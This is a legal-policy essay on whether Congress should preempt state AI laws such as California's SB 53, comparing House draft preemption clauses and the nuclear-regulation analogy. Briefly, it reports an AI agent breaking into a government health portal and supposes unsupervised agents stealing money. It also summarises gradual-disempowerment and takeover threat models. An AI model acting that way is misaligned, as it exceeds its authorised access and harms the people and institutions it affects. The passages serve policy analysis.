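| Workers protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Employers covered | Frontier developers | Almost any business that pays someone to work |
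| Dangers a worker may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Violations a worker may report | Violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Violations of federal law connected with AI |
| Main remedies | Court orders and attorney's fees, on top of remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

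SB 53 originally protected contractors too, but the legislature removed that protection. Employees outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

The federal bill has no computing threshold and no minimum number of casualties, so an engineer at a medical software company could use it to report that an AI tool endangered a handful of patients. The bill therefore does not separate catastrophic risk from other dangers. It also has no clause displacing state law, so SB 53's whistleblower rules could remain in force, much as the federal nuclear whistleblower statute did not displace Vera English's state claim.

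The bill's main addition to existing law is protection for people who report dangers that break no law. The institute LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature. Bullock (2026), who works there, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that legal frontier development could still threaten public safety. He criticizes the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan because it would protect only people who report violations of federal law, most of whom state laws already protect. If Congress replaced SB 53's whistleblower rules with a provision that narrow, a safety researcher who reported a lawful but dangerous training run could have less protection than today.

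Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests that the federal bill should also cover reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols. SB 53 already does this indirectly for large developers, because it makes breaking a published framework a violation and protects safety employees who report it.

A ban on retaliation affects safety indirectly. It discourages companies from punishing people who raise concerns, and a company may respond by fixing the problem. In *English*, the Supreme Court thought that similar pressure on a nuclear employer was neither direct nor substantial enough for federal law to displace state law. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Those duties prescribe part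 of how a company manages safety, so they would be harder to defend than a ban on retaliation if federal law occupied the field.

### Layoffs and gradual disempowerment

Bommasani and colleagues included whistleblowers in the scope of frontier policy but left out labor and the future of work. Most people would probably do the same. Federal law already requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and some states require more. A state might go further and charge companies a fee when they replace workers with AI, or require them to keep a person in charge of certain decisions. Such rules are obviously meant to protect people's incomes.

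Some researchers, however, think that replacing human labor could itself lead to catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems responsive partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
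3. If AI supplies the labor and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to change policy and public opinion in their favor.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the power to influence their future or even to feed themselves.

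Much of the argument depends on the second step. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. Businesses serve ordinary people largely because they have wages to spend. Governments have a similar reason to listen to citizens, whose work pays for public services. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less.

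Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push companies to replace human workers with AI, because a company that insisted on keeping them would lose business to one that did not. Labor law might speed this up, since employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for people, while AI systems carry few comparable costs. In a milder version of this scenario, people remain prosperous through investments or a basic income but lose control over the direction of the economy. In a harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy.

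This scenario could happen with every AI system doing exactly what its owner wanted, without a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes from its developer. It might end in human extinction, but the single-incident rule would exclude it from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, as when an AI system seizes control. An accumulative one builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken economic and political institutions until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilization, and violations of rights. States already regulate nearly all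 of these through consumer, privacy, labor and civil rights law.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that either scenario is likely. Both include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Societies facing mass unemployment would probably not slide toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Workers strike, voters change governments, and people sometimes choose not to use an available technology. He thinks both scenarios leave out such conflict because they treat technology as the main force in history.

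This objection is strongest against the last two steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They answer that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because the companies that gain from automation could use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them. This is possible but far from certain. The second step is also open to doubt. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil without neglecting its citizens, although it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

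State laws on automation and layoffs are a good example of the resistance Jedlička expects. If Congress barred states from passing them, the scenarios he criticizes would become somewhat more plausible.

State labor rules could also affect the risks that SB 53 does cover, such as an enormous theft by an unsupervised agent. Suppose a state tried to save accounting jobs by requiring companies to keep a person in charge of any AI agent that had replaced an accountant. Someone would then be supervising agents that handle a great deal of money, which would make such a theft less likely even if the legislature had never considered catastrophic risk.

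### Safety in its social setting

These examples support the broader argument that an AI system's safety cannot be separated from the society that uses it. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that safety depends on people and institutions as well as engineering, and that technologists should not decide alone which risks count.

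One argument against separating catastrophic-risk safety from other regulation is that a model's danger isn't fixed. The harm from a scam or a hack also depends on the defenses of banks and hospitals, and on the developer's own workplace. If Florida is right that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings, the failure was between managers and staff, and better filters might not have prevented it. A federal agency responsible only for testing and securing models could address some causes of a catastrophe, but the rest would fall under banking, hospital, employment and consumer rules.

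The definition of catastrophe is also a political choice. Legislators chose to count 51 serious injuries in one incident but not millions of livelihoods lost over ten years. There are practical reasons for that choice, but Kasirzadeh's account suggests that slow harms can be just as destructive. If Congress made the same definition the boundary of federal power, it would be taking a side on whether slow harms count as catastrophes.

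Later work extends the challenge from a model's immediate surroundings to society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which traces one route from job displacement to loss of control, concludes that much of that risk would have to be managed downstream, by guiding how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrived. If any of them is right, a state's response to mass layoffs could matter more for catastrophic risk than some federal technical standards.

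This is a largely convincing account of what causes catastrophes, and a good reason not to expect a federal safety agency to manage catastrophic risk by itself. But it may not show that the law cannot divide authority.

### Why every connection cannot count

If federal law preempted every state law connected to safety, no state law affecting AI developers would survive. A state property tax leaves a developer with less money for testing. Overtime rules affect how tired its security staff are, and school budgets affect how many competent engineers it can hire. Nuclear safety also depends on social conditions, since plants need alert operators and passable evacuation routes. Yet Congress reserved radiation safety for the federal government, and the Supreme Court assumed that state minimum wage laws still applied at nuclear plants.

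The challenge is therefore too broad. It would apply equally to every field that federal law has occupied, and courts have managed to decide what falls within those fields, though not always neatly.

The Supreme Court faced an extreme version of the problem in *New York State Conference of Blue Cross v. Travelers* (1995), which concerned a federal statute that displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Justice David Souter wrote that the Court could not take those words literally because, quoting Henry James, "relations stop nowhere". New York had added surcharges to the hospital bills of patients with commercial insurance, which gave benefit plans a reason to choose Blue Cross instead. The Court upheld the surcharges because they influenced the plans' choices without dictating them.

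A court could apply the same idea to AI by asking whether a developer can realistically obey a state law without changing how it trains, tests or secures its models. Bullock expects something similar from courts if Congress preempts state regulation of AI development, because courts have looked past a law's wording before. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law regulated.

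Most of the rules in this section would pass. A developer can obey a ban on false statements by telling the truth, and a ban on retaliation by not firing its critics. A layoff-notice requirement binds the employer, which is usually not the company that trained the model. A rule that keeps a person in charge of an AI agent also binds the employer, although the developer might have to add a way for that person to approve the agent's actions. SB 53's requirement for an internal reporting channel is a closer case because it governs how safety information moves through the company, but it still leaves decisions about the model to the developer.

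Court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT are much harder to defend under this test. If OpenAI could comply only by retraining the model, the order would probably be preempted, even if its only purpose was to protect children. Child-safety laws for chatbots have the same problem. State officials would have good reason to object, since consumer protection is supposed to be left to the states.

A clear advantage of a directness test over a purpose test is that legislators would not have to hide their reasons. Under a purpose test, a state senator who cited *Gradual Disempowerment* in the preamble to a layoff bill might turn an ordinary labor law into a preempted safety law. Idaho's lawyers would have to consider whether using the phrase "civilizational collapse" could expose their state's law to preemption.

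The test would be least reliable for large penalties. A developer that has to pay for misleading the public can in theory still build its models however it likes. But Souter accepted in *Travelers* that a state charge could be heavy enough to force a choice in practice, and few companies would treat a bill like Meta's $18 billion as mere influence. The Court did allow punitive damages against a nuclear company in *Silkwood*, though it relied on what Congress had assumed about state remedies. If Congress wanted the same result for AI, it would be wise to write it into the statute.

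## Attempts in Congress to draw the line by activity

Congress could save courts some of this work by writing a directness test into a statute. Two House proposals from 2026 come close, since both sort state laws mainly by the activity those laws regulate. The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would displace state rules on developing AI models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), their narrower July bill, would displace state rules on disclosures, audits and incident reports.

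According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House's framework would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing general laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. The White House's reason is that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. The argument has some force because a company usually trains a model once and offers it in every state, so a California rule about training also affects people in Ohio, unlike a California rule about how landlords use the model.

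### Model development in the June draft

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting its training goals, adjusting its weights, and deciding whether it meets the thresholds for release. Deploying a model means making it available to be used, copied or combined with other software.

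States would keep their generally applicable laws, their common-law remedies, and any law about activities "upon or after" deployment. The restriction would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. A court would probably uphold it under *Murphy*, even though it is worded as an order to the states, because in effect it frees developers from certain state duties.

This clause applies regardless of catastrophic risk or model size, but the draft's federal transparency and audit rules apply only to developers of frontier models. A state could therefore lose the power to regulate how a company trains a small model, with no federal rule to replace the state's.

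California's AB 2013 requires AI developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists it among the laws that the draft would preempt, and defends this by explaining that the draft would spare startups and open-source developers by concentrating transparency duties on frontier developers. It also lists the part of California's SB 942 that requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their products generate. The draft would replace that duty with voluntary federal standards. Neither law has much to do with catastrophic risk, so the draft was not an attempt to separate catastrophic risk from other AI regulation.

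Trahan's staff preferred the word "federalize" for what the draft would do to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. The draft would move similar duties into federal law, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. The law firm DLA Piper also concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the clause could preempt all three acts, along with other state laws that put obligations on developers.

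Even these acts cover activity both before and after deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess a model before releasing it, which concerns development. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents, many of which would happen after release. California could argue that it can keep the reporting duty for those incidents because they occur "upon or after" deployment.

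It is harder to tell whether a model used only inside a company is in development or deployed. Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party, but section 121 omits the third-party requirement. If giving a model to a company's own staff counts as deployment, then OpenAI had already deployed the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and a state could regulate such an agent's conduct. If only outside users count, the agent was still in development, and section 121 would shield it from state rules aimed at model development.

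### The dispute over the word "model"

Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have little to guide them. He places it between two phrases Congress has used before. "Relating to" is broader and can displace any state law with a connection to the subject. "Expressly regulates", from the federal statute on commercial email, is narrower and displaces a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. Bullock expects courts applying the June draft to judge a state law by what it does, and to strike it down if it mainly regulates development or if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models.

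His main precedent is *National Meat*, the 2012 decision against California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law bars states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and California argued that the ban regulated only what happened after slaughter. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because it would let any state regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a way the state disliked. By the same reasoning, a state could not regulate training by banning the sale of chatbots trained in a way it disliked.

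The precedent helps Bullock but is not decisive. He acknowledges that the meat statute's language is broader than the draft's. The Court also distinguished state bans on butchering horses for food, because under such a ban no horse would arrive at the slaughterhouse. A comparable AI law might forbid companies to offer companion chatbots to children, which would keep a product from some customers without regulating how companies train it.

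On a functional reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt several laws besides the three frontier acts:

- AB 2013, the California law on training data;
- the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which among other things forbids developing an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes;
- Colorado's SB 189, which regulates automated tools used in important decisions about people;
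- some California privacy regulations on automated decision-making.

He was less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but an operator might be able to comply only by changing how the model was trained. He worried most about laws that states have not written yet. The draft would have limited what states could pass from 2027 to 2029, when the dangers might be greater and harder to deny.

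Neil Chilson argues in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, published in his newsletter Out of Control, that Bullock misread the clause. He points out that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "model" development. The draft defines a model as a set of weights. Most of what states regulate is software built around a model, often one that another company trained. State laws tend to call the builders of such software "developers", but under section 121 their work comes after the model's deployment, and states can still regulate it.

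This distinction changes the result for several of Bullock's examples. TRAIGA's bans concern AI systems, and the act does not let the Texas attorney general seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Colorado's SB 189 applies mainly to companies that build decision-making tools, and Chilson thinks most of these companies are not model developers. Idaho's act requires chatbot operators to make disclosures, respond to suicidal users and protect minors. An operator can meet these requirements with account settings, filters, parental controls and human reviewers. The act shields a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

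Chilson concedes that AB 2013 probably regulates model development in part, as does a California privacy regulation on using personal information to train automated tools. So the two agree that section 121 would displace more than the three frontier acts, but disagree about how much more.

Chilson is right that the missing word matters, and his reading of the Idaho act is persuasive. But he supports his view by noting that only a few companies train frontier models, whereas section 121 covers "any" model and treats someone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the new version. A company that trains a small program to score job applicants has calculated weights from training data, so it has developed a model. Many of the tools that Colorado regulates could contain such a model. The draft would therefore probably displace SB 189 in some cases but not others, depending on whether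 the company had trained a model.

Bullock's functional test raises a harder problem, which the word "model" does not solve. If a state forbade chatbots to impersonate banks, a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's messages or by training the model to refuse. Under the test, the state is regulating deployment if the filter works well enough. If only retraining works, Bullock would expect a court to find the law preempted, while Chilson doubts that a law "specifically" regulates model development just because compliance requires it. A judge who followed Bullock would need evidence about how well filters work. That evidence could change, so a law that was invalid one year might become valid the next without amendment.

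This problem is worse because companies keep retraining models that the public already uses, and under section 121 each new version is in development until its release. For example, eight states want court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, which is already on the market, but OpenAI might have to train a new model to provide them.

Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, though he considered its federal framework the best yet proposed. He said he would accept one-to-one preemption, in which states would give up their rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting in exchange for strong federal rules on those subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange.

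### Three functions in the FRONTIER Act

Rep. Lori Trahan's office says section 9 of the July bill matches its preemption of state law to the "governance functions the Act occupies". The office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the kind of law the section targets. Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, an organization that promotes independent auditing of AI, praised the "narrower preemption", according to Capitol Releases.

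Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how a developer manages or tests for catastrophic risks, or other facts about a model that relate to those risks;
- submitting to outside audits, certification or similar checks on how a developer handles catastrophic risks;
- reporting safety or security incidents to a government.

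The disclosure and audit provisions would preempt a state law only if it regulates disclosures or audits and also relates to catastrophic risk. Requiring both an activity and a hazard makes them much narrower than section 121. AB 2013 would probably survive, because a company can summarize its training data without discussing catastrophic risk.

The combination also spares judges most of the forecasting that a line based on hazard alone would require. A judge can tell whether a state has demanded a report about biological weapons without estimating how many people the weapons might kill.

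The word "new" is likely to cause disputes, because SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and California could argue that its obligations are not new. A court would more likely read "new" as "additional to the federal obligations", because section 9 bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and because the sponsors wanted to displace SB 53. But on that reading, a state might be able to keep a duty that exactly copied a federal one. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the word.

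### Which incidents count

The incident-reporting provision is broader than the other two. Its heading refers to "frontier AI", but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and sets no computing threshold. The examples include the theft of model weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm, but also a "material failure of a safety mitigation", even if it harms no one. The provision defines a developer as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, even for internal use, but excludes companies that only deploy one.

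Under this definition, a hospital that trains a model to detect sepsis is a developer. If its state required hospitals to report injuries caused by AI models they had built, the hospital could argue that section 9 displaced the requirement. The state would answer that the heading limits the provision to frontier AI, that most of the examples are more serious, and that another part of section 9 lets states regulate how people use AI. The state might win, but it would have to defend a patient-safety rule in court under a clause that Congress wrote for catastrophes. Section 9 would not displace a law requiring hospitals to report every serious injury, whatever its cause, because such a law does not target AI developers.

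Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting issues in the bill could extend preemption from catastrophic-risk laws to laws about AI's dangers to patients and consumers. The incident-reporting provision is the most likely source of that problem, and Congress could largely fix it by limiting the provision to frontier models and catastrophic risks.

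Carson also objected to the timing. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its main rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal frameworks. Section 9 contains no such delay, so California could lose its power to require frameworks months before the federal duty began. Carson expects the market for independent assessors to take years to develop. The July bill also drops the three-year limit on preemption, so states would stay excluded until Congress changed the law.

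ARI does not reject the basic design, since it has published principles under which Congress could displace state law on a specific frontier-governance function, such as testing for catastrophic risk, if Congress first created a strong federal system. It opposes reading a federal law to occupy the wider field of AI regulation or letting compliance with federal rules protect companies from other claims. Its complaint about section 9 is therefore mostly that the text goes beyond the functions the sponsors had in mind.

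### Different rules for consumers and minors

Under a savings clause in Section 9, states could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate how deployers and users employ AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

The part on deployers and users mentions consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law, but it applies only if a state places no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". The part on minors has no such condition. A state could therefore require a developer to retrain a model that encouraged children to harm themselves and be confident that section 9 allowed it, but it could not rely on the part on deployers and users to require the same protection for adults.

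The difference would matter most for reporting. Because the savings clause protects laws about minors even in the three displaced areas, a state could require developers to report each time a model encouraged a 17-year-old to attempt suicide. The same requirement for a 19-year-old might fall within the incident-reporting provision and so not be protected.

The exception for minors has a political reason, since child-safety advocates had opposed the June draft. But it weakens the line between developing a model and using it. A company may use the same weights for teenagers and adults, so training that protects teenagers can also change what adults receive. The exception would also give legislators a reason to present general safety rules as child protection, much as legislators in states with nuclear plants learned to justify their laws by citing house prices.

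### Safeguards outside all three functions

Suppose a state requires developers to make their models refuse to run scams. This duty is not a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report, so it seems to fall outside the three areas that section 9 takes from the states.

A developer would point out that the consumer savings clause does not protect the law either, because the law imposes an obligation concerning training, and would argue that the clause's condition shows what Congress meant to forbid. This is a fairly weak argument, because a state law outside the preemption clause does not need saving. A stronger argument might be that the state's rule obstructs the federal system, since courts can find such a conflict even when a statute has an express preemption clause. But the obstruction would be hard to identify for scams far below the catastrophic threshold.

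The same reading of the FRONTIER Act would leave states some authority over catastrophic-risk safety. To guard against biological weapons, a state could order a developer to block help with a dangerous pathogen, but it could not make the developer publish its testing methods or hire an outsider to check them. Nuclear law does almost the opposite, because it denies states the power to set radiation safety standards.

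The sponsors may have wanted this. Apart from emergency orders, the bill does not itself prescribe particular safeguards, so a clause that matches its main functions would not cover them. But a federal system in which licensed assessors judge whether a model's mitigations are adequate would fit poorly with as many as fifty state lists of mandatory mitigations. If Congress wants those assessors to have the final say, it should include safeguards against catastrophic risk in section 9. It would then have to decide how to treat safeguards that also prevent ordinary crimes.

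The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar gap for emergency orders. Bullock recounts that on June 12, 2026 the federal government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would bind the president and federal agencies, but it does not mention governors. If a state ordered a company to stop offering a model, the company would probably have to argue that the order conflicted with the federal procedure.

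### Five laws under both clauses

The table compares how the two clauses would probably affect five laws. The entries for the June draft reflect the disagreement between Bullock and Chilson.

| State law | June draft, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Displaces the rules on frameworks and testing before release; reporting of later incidents might survive | Displaces the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents; the ban on retaliation survives |
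| California AB 2013, training-data summaries | Displaces at least the duty to document how a company trained a model | Probably leaves it in force |
| Texas TRAIGA | Probably leaves the rules on software in force; a ban on training a harmful model is at risk | Probably leaves it in force |
| Idaho's chatbot act | Probably leaves it in force | Leaves most or all of it in force |
| Hypothetical law requiring models to refuse to run scams | Displaces it if compliance requires training; a filter might save it | Probably leaves it in force, though the consumer savings clause does not protect it |

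Both proposals would displace most of SB 53, but some of its provisions are hard to classify. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk concerns disclosure, so the FRONTIER Act would probably displace it and leave the state's general deception laws in place. A large developer's duty to give whistleblowers monthly updates also, read literally, requires disclosure to another "person" about how the company handles catastrophic risk. A developer might use that wording to challenge the internal reporting channel, even though the July bill offers whistleblowers no federal protection in exchange.

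The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both draw the line by activity, but they choose different activities and so would divide the fuller scam law imagined at the start of this inquiry in nearly opposite ways. That law would require developers to monitor accounts, report scams and train models to refuse. Under the June draft, the state could keep the monitoring and reporting duties, which apply after deployment, but would probably lose the training duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could probably keep the monitoring and training duties but would lose the reporting duty, because a scam that gets through is arguably a failed safety mitigation.

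An activity line can still be useful, since a court can usually recognize an audit or a training requirement. But its merit depends on which activities Congress lists, and neither list corresponds closely to catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act makes the size of the harm decisive in one provision. It would protect licensed assessors from federal and state lawsuits over losses resulting from a catastrophic risk. The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. If an assessor carelessly approved a model that stole $1.2 billion in one unsupervised scheme, the victims could not sue the assessor. If the model stole $180 million, this immunity would probably not apply, and the victims could try to sue under state law.

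### The Senate negotiations

Senators discussed drawing the line by hazard. On September 11, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that a proposed bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the federal government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

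The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws about "certain risks" from AI models. One Senate aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If the bill covered only risks like these, it would be limited to the hazards that are easiest to separate from ordinary state law.

Some negotiators described the subject more broadly than others. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test models for sophisticated cyberattacks as well. Federal testing for cyberattacks need not displace any state law, but adding hacking to the preemption list could displace state rules meant to protect small businesses.

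Nobody had published the bill's text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reviewed the talks on September 14, so the exact boundary is unknown. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties had no agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until the lame-duck session after the November election. Congress had not enacted a bill by early December.

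### A federal floor

In November attention shifted to proposals that would make federal law a floor. Trahan revised her proposal in this direction. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. Jacobs is preparing it with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

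A federal floor, which states could exceed, would greatly reduce the need to separate catastrophic risk from other subjects. If federal law required developers to report a stolen model within 15 days, California could require a report within three, and no court would have to decide whether the state's rule concerned safety, crime or consumer protection. The scam law could keep all three of its duties as long as a developer could obey both those duties and the federal rules.

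A floor would also preserve the main advantage of federal regulation. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to write and administer technical rules. The Illinois act requires annual audits but gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so the most lenient auditors may get the most work. Bullock calls xAI's published framework "barebones", but California cannot easily demand a better one. These weaknesses are good reasons for Congress to create a strong federal regulator, but they do not show that it must also stop states from going further.

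Both House proposals already let state attorneys general choose to receive confidential reports from the federal system and sue developers that break the federal rules. Several governments would then enforce one standard, which protects the public if federal officials lose interest in enforcing it. But the states could not respond to a danger that the standard did not cover.

Technology companies would prefer a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for one after tech companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut. Companies can tolerate different reporting deadlines, since they can meet the shortest one everywhere. Different rules about training are a more serious problem, because the strictest state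 could end up setting national policy. The White House makes the same argument about interstate effects. A federal floor would not solve this problem, because states could still set stricter rules.

A court also cannot always tell which of two rules is stricter. Suppose federal law required developers to keep customers' conversations for a year so that investigators could look for work on weapons, and a state privacy law required developers to delete them after 30 days. Both rules protect people, but a developer could not obey both. The federal rule would prevail because the two directly conflict. If federal law only encouraged developers to keep the conversations, a judge would have to decide whether the state law obstructed federal safety policy, even though Congress had called its rules a floor.

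## Where the nuclear analogy fails, and which other statutes fit better

People who think a federal floor would be too weak sometimes point to nuclear power, where states may not add their own safety rules. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in several ways. Only a few companies train frontier models, training is very expensive, and the federal government has a national security interest in the technology. Both technologies also carry a small chance of very large harm that could spread beyond the company's home state.

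Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, explain why such features favor federal regulation. On one common economic view, each issue should go to the most local government that can manage it and bears the full effects of its choices. A state rule about training fails that test because it also affects people in other states. The federal government also has experts on biological and chemical weapons, and it can recruit AI specialists more easily than most states can. The NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility, which would be hard for a state agency to match. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, also thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

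The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) credits centralized federal regulation with helping the United States lead in both civilian and military uses of nuclear technology. The record is more mixed. Heflin describes an early surge of reactor building followed by a long dormancy, which he attributes to politics, a poor economic climate, construction costs and accidents. In 2023 a unit in Georgia became the country's first newly constructed reactor since 1996. Critics also accuse the NRC of slowing innovation more than safety required, as Fu and Phillips-Robins acknowledge. A single regulator spares companies from following fifty sets of state rules, but if it is slow, they cannot try another state.

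These are good reasons for the federal government to regulate frontier AI, but excluding the states requires further justification. Nuclear power had several other features that made it easier to exclude the states.

### A hazard that officials can measure

An inspector can measure a dose of radiation, but the nearest equivalent in AI law, the training threshold of 10^26 operations, is only a proxy for danger. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that progress in chips and algorithms may eventually move some development out of huge data centers and onto less specialized hardware. The threshold would then be a less reliable proxy.

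A defender of the analogy could reply that regulators do not need a perfect measure and can supplement the count with tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests work better for biological weapons than for fraud, because they cannot show the eventual scale of fraud. An agency would also have to defend its tests in court, because judges strike down federal rules that are "arbitrary and capricious". Mark and Scher therefore expect an AI agency to need considerable research before it begins writing rules.

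### A reactor stays where it is

Nuclear law controls sites and materials. Scientists had published much of the physics behind the atomic bomb before the war, but building a bomb or a reactor also takes materials that the public cannot easily get. Frontier training also requires physical resources, including data centers full of advanced chips.

Data centers are probably the part of AI most like nuclear plants. A county that objects to one is probably worried about its electricity use, water use or noise, and nuclear law leaves most such concerns to the states. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the governance that data centers need with the systems that developed around railroads, electricity and communications, and calls for states and the federal government to debate it openly. But the resemblance does not help much with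 catastrophic risk, because a reactor mainly endangers people who live near it, while a dangerous model trained in Ohio could endanger people in Oregon as much as people nearby.

Once training ends, the model is a file. As Mark and Scher point out, anyone who has the weights can copy and distribute them, which is impossible with a reactor. If a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may run the model on their own machines, and no single company is in the position of an NRC license holder. The *English* test, which depends on decisions by the people who build or operate a nuclear facility, would be hard to apply because the builder would have no further control over those copies and the operators could be anyone.

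A federal agency could still regulate the decision to publish a model. After that, a government can do little except pursue the people who misuse it, and the states largely handle ordinary fraud.

The nuclear analogy fits better when a company keeps a model on its own servers. The company can monitor, change or withdraw the model, somewhat as a plant operator can shut down a reactor, and a federal rule applied to that one company can cover every user's access to the model.

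### State concerns with a subject of their own

A nuclear plant sells electricity, and radiation is an unwanted by-product. A state commission can therefore set the price of the electricity without regulating how the plant contains the radiation. A general-purpose model's harmful outputs, by contrast, are text, code and images, just like its useful ones, so a state that regulates the harmful outputs is regulating the product.

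Many state AI laws avoid this difficulty because they concern particular uses. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states banned using AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 dealt with political advertising. A federal rule about pathogens would rarely conflict with these laws. The difficulty arises when a state requires a developer to prevent misuse, because safeguards against different kinds of misuse overlap.

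### What the states gave up

Excluding states from nuclear safety took little away from them, because they had never regulated it. The federal government initially monopolized nuclear technology mainly because of its military uses. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act moved control over weapons development from the military to a federal civilian commission. Heflin quotes the Supreme Court's later conclusion that Congress contemplated "no significant role" for the states even when it ended the monopoly. The 1959 amendments then gave the states somewhat more authority.

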